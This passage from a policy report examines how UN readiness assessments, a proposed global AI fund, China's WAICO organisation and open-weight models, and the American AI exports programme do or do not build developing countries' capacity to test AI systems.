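| Government of Japan | 24, in batches of six, 12 and six |
| European Commission | 18 |

These grants cover 57 countries if no country is counted twice. Each grant funds a project with an end date. For example, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists a UNESCO project for Africa and small island states that began in 2022 and was due to end in 2024.

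Some of the findings are useful for planning AI tests. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. According to Kenya's assessment, 17 percent of rural residents were connected to the internet, compared with 44 percent of city residents, so recruiting test participants online would miss most rural Kenyans.

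### Chile's new policy

Chile was in the first batch of countries, with Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. UNESCO says it worked on the assessment for a year with the Chilean government and the firm Foresight Consultancy, partly to recommend changes to Chile's national AI policy. The assessment found that ministries did not coordinate well on data quality and management, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. It also found little information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities. In May 2024 Chile published an updated AI policy, and the government sent an AI bill to Congress.

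This is the sequence UNESCO hopes for, but the assessment was not the only influence. Chile had published its first AI policy in 2021, before the methodology existed, so officials were already working on the subject. The bill also sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Neither the policy nor the bill would by itself give Chile a team that can test a model.

In other countries the institutions came before the assessment. El Salvador already had a national AI agency, which worked with UNESCO on its report, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. India announced its AI safety institute a year before it launched its assessment in February 2026. UNESCO therefore can't be credited with every AI body in the countries it has assessed.

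There seems to be no independent review of whether the assessments change what governments do. UNESCO arranged peer review of the reports at its 2025 forum on AI ethics and is preparing a synthesis of the completed ones, but it runs both exercises itself. In the questionnaire, UNESCO repeatedly asks whether anyone has assessed how well a particular law or strategy works. Donors could reasonably ask whether anyone has assessed how well the questionnaire works.

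A review of the readiness assessments shouldn't be difficult, because UNESCO has introduced them in batches. An evaluator could compare countries from an early batch with similar countries that were still waiting to be assessed, and check which recommendations the early group had funded and carried out. A second assessment of the same country would also show what had changed.

Other UN agencies also assess AI readiness. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had completed 26 national assessments by July 2026 and was working on ten more, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). The ITU published the second edition of its own framework in January, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* (2026). A small ministry could have to answer similar questions from UNESCO, UNDP and the ITU before any of them pays for someone to test AI systems.

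### Five tiers and a minimum

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, in which they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which divides countries into five tiers.

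| Tier | What a country typically has | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few specialists, and no AI strategy or no plan to carry one out | A minimum of computing, data, skills and reusable models; a strategy; a national AI centre |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, and pilots in health, education or farming | More computing and a few priority sectors |
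| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, and some start-ups | Larger computing and data systems, and money for start-ups |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, with a skilled workforce | The ability to train large models |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own leading models and research | Continued cooperation with other countries |

The most important step is from tier 0 to tier 1. To take it, a country needs what the report calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of computing power, data, skills and the ability to adapt models that others have trained. It also needs a national strategy and international partners. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

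This minimum includes almost no testing of AI systems. The national AI centre would manage shared equipment, lead training, study what each sector needs and take part in talks on standards. Regulators would learn enough to write sensible laws. The report calls for countries to experiment safely with AI, but doesn't specify who would check that a diagnostic tool was safe before a hospital tried it. Its discussion of evaluation is mostly about whether the fund's own projects have worked.

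Fixing the omission would cost little, because testers need the same computers, data and skills as the people who adapt models. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island countries. If the fund raised $1 billion to $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. Five percent of that would be roughly $540,000 to $1.6 million, enough to employ a few testers for several years and pay native speakers to judge the models' replies.

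### How the fund would work

The money would go into a single pool. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would judge proposals. The fund would start mainly with tier 0 countries and try to move a first group to tier 1 within two to four years. It would close once it had met its goals. It would rely on grants, because private investors see little prospect of profit in these countries.

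One model for the AI fund is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Governments and other local groups design the programmes, and the Global Fund releases money as they meet agreed targets. The AI fund would need targets that are as hard to fake as a health target such as the number of patients treated. If it paid countries for publishing a strategy or opening a centre, it would reward reforms that exist only on paper, a problem Pritchett and colleagues warn about. It could instead pay countries that have tested a public chatbot in their main languages and published the results.

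A second model is the vaccine bond. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. The vaccine alliance Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The arrangement makes money available sooner, but donors still have to pay, with interest.

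Bonds also suit AI less well than vaccines. A vaccine given today may protect a child for decades, but AI chips can be outdated within a few years, long before donors finish paying for them. The UN suggests using bonds for data centres, whose buildings and power connections last longer. Testers' salaries are a yearly cost, so a regular grant would suit them better than a bond.

The report also proposes voluntary levies. A group of large technology platforms could give 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, and cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar contributions. The idea was inspired by a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Passengers had to pay that charge in the countries that adopted it, but a technology company could stop donating at any time. To raise $1 billion, the platforms would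 have to include $10 trillion of transactions at 0.01 percent, or $2 trillion at 0.05 percent.

Other options include debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels a country's debt if the country spends the same amount on AI capacity, and combining grants with loans from development banks. A debt swap could work without a new fund, since the creditor and the debtor could agree on it directly. But a government already struggling to repay would have to find the money for AI in its own budget, possibly at the expense of schools or clinics.

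*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that UN plans of this kind rely on private companies for investment and expertise, and could make poor countries more dependent on those companies. The risk is greatest for testing. If a platform paid for a country's AI centre and supplied its computing credits, the centre's staff would have an obvious reason to judge that platform's products leniently. The UN proposes to publish contributions to the fund and limit commercial influence over it. It could also use only money from governments and foundations to pay for testing.

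### An appeal without pledges

Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which he said was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). The fund still did not exist five months later, when the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still calling for its "establishment" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

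The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund has attracted $8.6 million in commitments for all its work since its launch in 2023, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Guterres's target for the proposed AI fund is about 350 times as much. The existing fund spent its AI money on keeping experts and governments engaged while the General Assembly negotiated two new bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It is now raising money to help run both bodies, including money for travel by people from developing countries.

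The General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The two aims overlap, because a country that learns to test AI gains both capacity and safety, but the proposed fund's minimum largely separates them.

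The UN's abstract of the co-chairs' summary calls for "sustained investment" without naming a fund or a sum (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Governments had already endorsed AI capacity-building in other texts, including a 2024 General Assembly resolution sponsored by China, so another general endorsement does little to make funding more likely. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but Tanner and colleagues note that it has no mandate to meet after that.

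### What the scientific panel adds

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions (South Centre, 2026). The panel's job is to assess the evidence without telling governments what to do, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026).

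The panel has covered testing much more fully than the plan for the fund does. Its July report calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The report also warns that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on, and notes that developers still carry out many safety assessments themselves (The Next Web (2026)).

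The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the findings of a brief on capacity-building that the panel published in November. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing leading models, and that applications built for specific tasks in health and farming have already produced documented benefits. It also found that models and their safeguards can work less well outside English, as the joint tests and the African benchmarks showed, and that a country can check this for itself using test sets written with native speakers. The panel includes the ability to evaluate and govern AI among the things that decide whether a country benefits from it.

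These findings give the secretary-general's office a good reason to revise its minimum, now more than a year old, and add a small testing team to it. The panel can't require this because its mandate excludes policy recommendations.

### A network of training centres

The UN has made more progress with a cheaper idea, a network of national centres that teach one another about AI. Saudi Arabia and Kenya called for it during a General Assembly session. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions. Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can offer the others, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Six centres had met in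 Dakar, and the network planned another meeting in Riyadh before July.

So far its best-documented activity is an online programme that teaches women about AI, which began at a UNESCO centre in Saudi Arabia. The course takes 26 hours and leads to a basic Microsoft certificate. In one year 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The organisers give a completion rate of 89 percent, but only about a fifth of those who registered finished, so the rate must leave most of them out. More than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry have also trained through the programme. Such a course can help an official use AI and ask a vendor better questions, but 26 hours is far too short to train someone to test AI systems.

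The network could do more for testing without much new money. India's centre, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has twice taken part in Singapore's red-teaming challenges, and Kenya's safety institute has written and annotated tests in Kiswahili. Either country could add a short apprenticeship to its offer sheet (its list of services). Two or three people from Guinea or Ethiopia would help with a real test and then run a small one at home. The host would need to pay for travel and a few weeks of its experts' time. But a centre with no spare staff can't provide much of what it lists.

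### Why reports and meetings are easier to fund

A readiness assessment has a set price and deadline and ends with a report, so a donor can pay for assessments in six countries, receive six reports and close the project. A testing team, by contrast, needs salaries every year and may find nothing dramatic for a long time. A donor that starts paying those salaries also has to decide when to stop, and the team may collapse when the funding ends.

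Readiness assessments also carry little political risk, because UNESCO does not rank countries and writes each roadmap in consultation with the government concerned. A good testing team, by contrast, will eventually report that a ministry has bought a bad product or that a donor country's company sells one. Meetings carry even less risk than assessments, because delegates can agree that capacity matters without agreeing on who should pay for it.

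The assessments are still useful. A government that doesn't know which ministries use AI should find out before it hires testers, and a consultation can bring together officials who have never discussed the subject. The assessments become a problem when one leads only to another. Japan, the European Commission and the McGovern Foundation could prevent this by withholding part of each grant until the government chooses one recommendation, then spending that money to carry it out. UNESCO could also add, at almost no cost, a question on whether anyone tests the AI that public bodies use.

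### The case for bilateral aid

The secretary-general's report contains much of the case for direct aid between countries. It warns that new AI funds may duplicate one another's administration, compete for money and misjudge what countries need. It also acknowledges that existing UN funds have little AI expertise and do not always pay money directly to governments. A new global fund would need a secretariat, rules and expert panels before it could make its first grant, whereas Britain and Canada already run AI4D.

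Donors also like to keep control of their money. The report's proposed coordination platform would allow this, since funders would share information but still make their own decisions. A government that would never give $50 million to a UN pool might spend it through its own aid agency.

Some bilateral help is already large. India offers about 10,000 fully funded training places a year to foreign officials, in nearly 400 courses, and plans to increase the number of courses that cover AI. Germany's GIZ teaches officials to set up regulatory sandboxes, assess the effects of algorithms and write purchasing rules for AI, which are close to the skills a regulator needs. According to the United Nations, more than 87 percent of graduates of the GIZ training "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. That figure is hard to interpret, because an official can't carry out a national strategy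 alone and the report doesn't explain how GIZ counted.

The main weakness of bilateral aid is that donors favour some countries over others. Alesina and Dollar's findings suggest that allies and former colonies would be helped before other countries. The UN report makes a similar point about AI. In April 2025 a summit in Rwanda announced a $60 billion fund for Africa, but even if it reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements. The African money is uncertain too, since the UN found that several of the new initiatives had not clearly identified their funding sources.

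On balance, bilateral aid is better for countries that already have a willing donor, at least until the UN fund has money. The UN could then concentrate on the countries that donors overlook. Giving each of those 48 states $500,000 a year for testing would cost $24 million a year, or $96 million over four years, which is less than a tenth of the smallest fund Guterres proposed. Many of the 48 are small islands with too few specialists for a team of their own, so the money would pay for more testing if neighbours shared one.

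## China's training courses, infrastructure offers and new AI organisation

China offers developing countries training places, help with data centres, and AI models that anyone can download. It has promoted this offer at the UN since 2024 and founded an international organisation for the purpose in July 2026. The models are probably the most useful part for anyone who wants to test AI, although Chinese companies released them for other reasons.

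### From a UN resolution to a new organisation

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote. China had put forward the resolution with a core group of other states. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Resolutions of this kind express agreement but do not oblige anyone to provide funding.

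China followed it with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. A foreign ministry statement reposted by NetEase says the plan lists ten actions for China to take and covers infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data and security governance. Only some of the actions are easy to check. According to the state newspaper Global Times, China promised to hold ten AI seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

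China and Zambia also started a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, according to a side-event summary published by the United Nations (2025). Such groups are informal and usually have no budget of their own. Diplomats from interested countries meet in them to promote a subject at the UN.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the proposal contained few logistical and administrative details. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

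### Members, charter and first months

360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists the original 29 founding members. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed two weeks later. By November there were 38, one more than the table shows.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
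|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Southeast Asia | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Rest of Asia | China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Iran |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
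| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and India stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. China later invited the EU to join, approaching the European Commission in October, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington called on the United States to join the next month.

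The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is not part of the UN. Kazakhstan's government says WAICO will deal only with civilian uses of AI (Zakon.kz, *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*). Russia's government says WAICO's main functions include aligning technical standards, helping different systems work together and encouraging open-source development (Interfax, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*). The work on standards could include testing if members decided to write standards for it.

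WAICO's budget is unclear. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová writes that little is known about how the organisation will work or who will fund it. She thinks WAICO mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries.

In November China became the first member to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as its effective date, but gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement.

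WAICO held its first summit in Beijing that month, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Judging by the title, Iran wanted a department for AI ethics, so members were apparently still discussing which departments the organisation should have. Four months is too soon to expect much work from WAICO, but it would be reasonable to ask for a published budget and a list of projects by its first anniversary.

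### Who goes on the courses

President Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China will offer the places through cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS.

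That is 1,000 places a year, compared with about 10,000 that India offers foreign officials in all subjects. If China divided its places equally among WAICO's 37 other founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That would be plenty to build a small testing team, provided the recipient chose suitable people and the courses taught testing.

Officials have already attended workshops in China. Ahmed Saleh, who directs innovation and international digital affairs at Egypt's foreign ministry, attended one in Shanghai in October 2025. He said China had held three workshops in the 15 months since the UN resolution, which he called "remarkably fast", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). If those workshops counted towards the ten promised seminars, China had ten weeks to hold the other seven, but it may have counted workshops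 and seminars separately.

Saleh had also visited in May. He said his goal this time was to strengthen cooperation between Egypt and China on AI, and he was impressed by China's progress with generative models. That goal makes sense for a diplomat, and his contacts may help Egypt get equipment or a better price, but someone who tests AI systems would need practice with real evaluations. This is only one participant's account, published by the host city, and engineers may attend different courses.

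It is unclear how much time the courses spend on safety testing rather than applications. Security governance is one of the five areas in China's 2024 plan. In July 2026 China also released an action plan on AI ethics, which covers risk-based regulation and help for developing countries with governance, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. But the Chinese government mainly publicises applications when it presents its cooperation abroad. Its planning commission publishes ten case studies a year, and the latest set covers more countries and more uses of AI than before, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

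Some of the cooperation lasts longer than a workshop. In September 2026 Belarus's academy of sciences and Jilin University agreed to set up a joint laboratory for AI and new materials, according to BelTA's *Перцов*. A similar arrangement could work for AI testing, since China has specialists in the subject, including some at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. These specialists could take on a few Ethiopian or Lao engineers for six months to work on a test in the engineers' own language.

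### What testers gain from open weights

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. In August 2026 K3 ranked third among AI models on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's. Chatham House reports that it costs much less to use than the leading American models. It is open-weight, so users can download, run and modify it. Users have downloaded Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, nearly a billion times.

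Open weights solve one of the problems that African and Indian testers have with closed models. Testers of African languages lost access to Grok 3 and Grok 4 partway through a study, and India lost access to Claude Mythos. Nobody can withdraw a model that a tester has already downloaded. The tester can run the same questions again in two years, look inside the model for the cause of a failure, and publish the results without risking the loss of an account. In Adan and colleagues' terms, open weights give an evaluator control over model access, which is one part of infrastructure authority.

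They don't provide the computing power. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even if each takes only four bits, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. That is more than twice the minimum Dias gives for testing a large model. A small team would have to rent that many GPUs or pay a company to run K3, and would then depend on that company. Smaller Chinese models are much easier to run. India's IT ministry ran a version of DeepSeek on a single GPU.

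A downloaded model also comes with its developer's safety training. Chinese developers have to think first of their home market, where the 2023 rules for public generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes those rules as part of China's effort to introduce safety assessments and labels for AI-generated content. A model trained for that market may avoid answering a student in Lusaka who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. It may also have had little training in refusing fraudsters who write in Bemba, though the same is true of American models.

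There is little evidence on how these models behave in recipients' languages. India's pilot tested a DeepSeek model, but with too few questions to show much. Blablová writes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, but she doesn't name the studies, and the finding may not hold for newer models or in other languages.

Open weights also make testing harder, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, or improve its refusals in Kiswahili. A test of Moonshot's original model is therefore weak evidence of how a version modified by a start-up in Nairobi will behave. The government would have to ask the start-up for its own test results, or test that version too.

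The supply of new open models may not last. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download their models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models, but it questions whether openness is as secure as they think. Chinese developers may also struggle to pay for new models because companies can't charge much for a model that anyone may copy, argues Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to the CEIAS collection. If the supply stopped, recipients would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

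### Data centres, cloud services and standards

China's 2025 action plan gives developing countries priority for help with clean electricity, networks, computing power and data centres. The plan calls for a unified system of standards for computing power, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Xi has also promised an AI weather-warning system.

Equipment of this kind tends to tie a country to its supplier. Software written for one company's chips often needs more work before it runs on another's, and moving a ministry's records between cloud services takes time and money. Technicians also learn the supplier's tools by using them every day. Blablová expects China's norms to spread more through its infrastructure and models than through official documents. If so, recipient countries may adopt Chinese technical standards without their legislators voting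 on them.

Cai and Guan, two Chinese scholars in Shanghai, share some of the worry about dependence. They warn that some developing countries risk being locked in by technology, capital and rules at once. They recommend "non-lock-in" clauses in cooperation agreements with foreign suppliers, and want regions to recognise one another's testing tools. A non-lock-in clause could, for example, let a health ministry export its data in a common format and switch suppliers without a penalty.

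A recipient could also ask the supplier to reserve eight GPUs for testing by the country's regulator or a university. These would be a tiny part of a large data centre, but enough to test many open models. The contract should let the testers choose what to run on them and publish the results. This would be easiest to negotiate before construction starts, while the supplier still wants the deal.

### Sovereignty, equal access and political conditions

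China presents its offer as a matter of fairness. Xi said in Shanghai that he wanted to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". The guiding principles of the 2025 plan, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include respect for sovereignty and a focus on development. In practice, respect for sovereignty means that each government decides how to regulate AI, and Beijing does not ask it to adopt a law like the EU's or meet conditions on human rights.

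Some evidence supports this case. The 2024 resolution attracted sponsors from far beyond China's allies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that every nation needs "a seat at the table". Xinhua is a state news agency with reason to choose a favourable quotation, but Guterres has long made the same argument when appealing for a UN fund. Open weights are also available to countries that China dislikes. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* quotes Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who objects to putting "everything under a geopolitical lens". People who benefit, such as a farmer in Laos who gets a better flood warning, probably don't mind that China gains influence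 as a result.

One critic, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, is concerned about repression. He argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of sovereignty frees governments from human rights law, and that training officials and setting standards gradually change what other countries regard as good practice. One sign of this is that Chinese proposals already appear in other organisations' texts. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a group of mostly Asian states, welcomed both China's action plan and the Group of Friends, according to GMT8 Press (2025). But China is the SCO's leading member, so a similar text from the African Union would be stronger evidence.

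Caster also warns about the spread of authoritarian technology, but gives no example of surveillance that involves WAICO. The danger depends partly on who runs the system. The operator of a foreign cloud service may be able to see what a ministry stores there, but a model running on the ministry's own computers need not send anything to its developer. A recipient government can also use AI to watch its own citizens. Foreign training in AI testing wouldn't prevent that, and outsiders have less power to object when an offer comes without human rights conditions.

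Others think China wants votes. India's World argues that Beijing is courting developing countries because they are the majority in the forums that will negotiate AI rules, and Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. This is plausible, but WAICO's 38 founding members make up only a fifth of the UN's membership and disagree on many issues. WAICO has also not yet clearly changed any vote. The 2024 resolution passed by consensus, and the General Assembly approved its scientific panel on AI before WAICO existed. For now, China is more likely to gain a group of governments that will propose and defend texts it likes.

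### Why governments accept, and which rules they follow

Governments give practical reasons for joining. Kazakhstan wants to learn from other countries and narrow the technological gap. Belarus hopes to use China's cooperation centres to train specialists and develop standards jointly. Russia is more a supplier than a recipient, and its deputy prime minister told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian products abroad. Iran wants affordable access to models and computing power, and its delegate in Beijing complained about "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. An offer without political conditions may be the only one available to a country under sanctions.

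García Herrero thinks that cost and access matter more in developing countries than small gains on benchmarks. Saleh praised China for acting quickly, and a ministry that needs a chatbot can download the Chinese model Qwen today. Blablová argues that sudden changes in American policy on who may use Anthropic's models also make China look like the more predictable partner, even though Beijing is considering its own restrictions.

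Countries have used Chinese AI technology without adopting Chinese rules. Kenya and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, but both have drafted AI laws that use the EU's risk tiers. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and has signed a declaration with Anthropic. India belongs to an American-led coalition and not to WAICO, but its IT ministry included DeepSeek in its pilot. GSMA and Zindi used Qwen 2.5 to help score their African safety contest, with categories of harm unrelated to Chinese law. These examples mostly involve large countries or well-connected organisations. A small state that gets its network, data centre and models from one supplier may find it harder to combine technology and rules from different sources.

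Kenya is well placed to find out how independent WAICO's members are. Its safety institute could test Qwen and Kimi K3 in Kiswahili, using prompts it already knows from the joint tests, and present the results in Shanghai. Paying native speakers to mark the replies would cost little, though running K3 would cost extra. If the results were bad and China responded by helping to fix the models, its promise of cooperation without political conditions would be much more convincing.

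## American AI export packages and development-bank loans

The United States competes with China's offer mainly by selling technology. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of American companies assemble everything a foreign government needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications, and US officials help them find buyers and loans. The World Bank and other development banks also lend for digital systems, but they can withhold part of a loan until the borrower passes a law or sets up a regulator.

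### What a package contains

President Trump created the programme in July 2025 with *Executive Order 14320* (Trump, 2025). The order calls for "full-stack" packages, which cover every layer of technology that an AI service needs. The Commerce Department invited companies to apply through the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), and the table summarises the terms. A "country of concern" is one that US law treats as a security threat, such as China or Russia.

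| Layer | What it includes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks | Normally at least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Systems for preparing and labelling data | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | At least 51% American-owned, or an open-weight model that an American company installs and supports |
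| Security | Protection for the models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern; measures in line with American or comparable cybersecurity standards |
| Applications | Tools for hospitals, schools, farms or government offices | No supplier from a country of concern |

Each group must offer all five layers, but buyers don't have to take them all. The business software company Salesforce, for example, sells AI agents that run on its own cloud and use its own models or those of other companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. No package can include Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi K3.

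The security terms are meant to keep out intruders and rival states. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, agencies are to support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and secure their systems, and Commerce weighs cybersecurity and export controls when choosing among them. But neither its eligibility rules nor its selection criteria require testing whether a model is accurate, safe or unbiased in the buyer's country, so a chatbot could meet every security standard and still give a pregnant woman in Dar es Salaam bad advice in Swahili. Training for the buyer's staff is optional.

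### Who pays

Trump's order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, insurance and feasibility studies as ways to support the packages. The main lender is the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a government agency that finances American exports. EXIM launched an AI initiative in May 2026 and spoke of "potentially billions" in financing (EXIM, 2026).

EXIM can lend a ministry the money to buy American servers, or guarantee a commercial bank's loan. The exporter gets paid, and the ministry repays the lender over several years, normally even if the system performs poorly. For technology that Commerce has designated, EXIM also counts some foreign-made parts when it calculates how much it can lend. EXIM estimates that this raises the amount by more than $80 million, or about a third.

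EXIM is allowed up to $135 billion in outstanding loans and had used about $34 billion of that, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. AI exporters have to share the rest with sellers of aircraft, power plants and the other exports EXIM supports.

Buyers' finances are a tighter constraint. EXIM needs a reasonable assurance that a borrower will repay, which the poorest governments may be unable to give. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves much of the developing world little room for expensive AI policies.

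At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, named financing and a lack of technical skills as the two extra barriers that developing countries face. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he announced new AI programmes at several American finance and aid agencies. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Treasury is also launching a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. The fund's size and terms are unclear.

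### Thirty-three packages and no known buyer

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce chose 33 packages on 16 November. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). By then Commerce had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official government language in September.

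The chosen packages go on a list that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. Their sellers can also get faster export reviews and introductions to lenders, but are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

No developing country is publicly known to have bought one of the 33 packages. The Commerce Department chose them less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to judge demand from sales.

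A deal with Qatar, a rich country, gives some idea of the terms the US government wants, although the U.S. Department of Commerce has not described it as part of the programme. The deal allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar must control who can reach the chips in person or over a network, and check who its customers are. The US government will monitor compliance. The announcement mentions no tests of the models that will run on the chips. Two-thirds of the chips are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, so those companies would keep much of the authority over the infrastructure.

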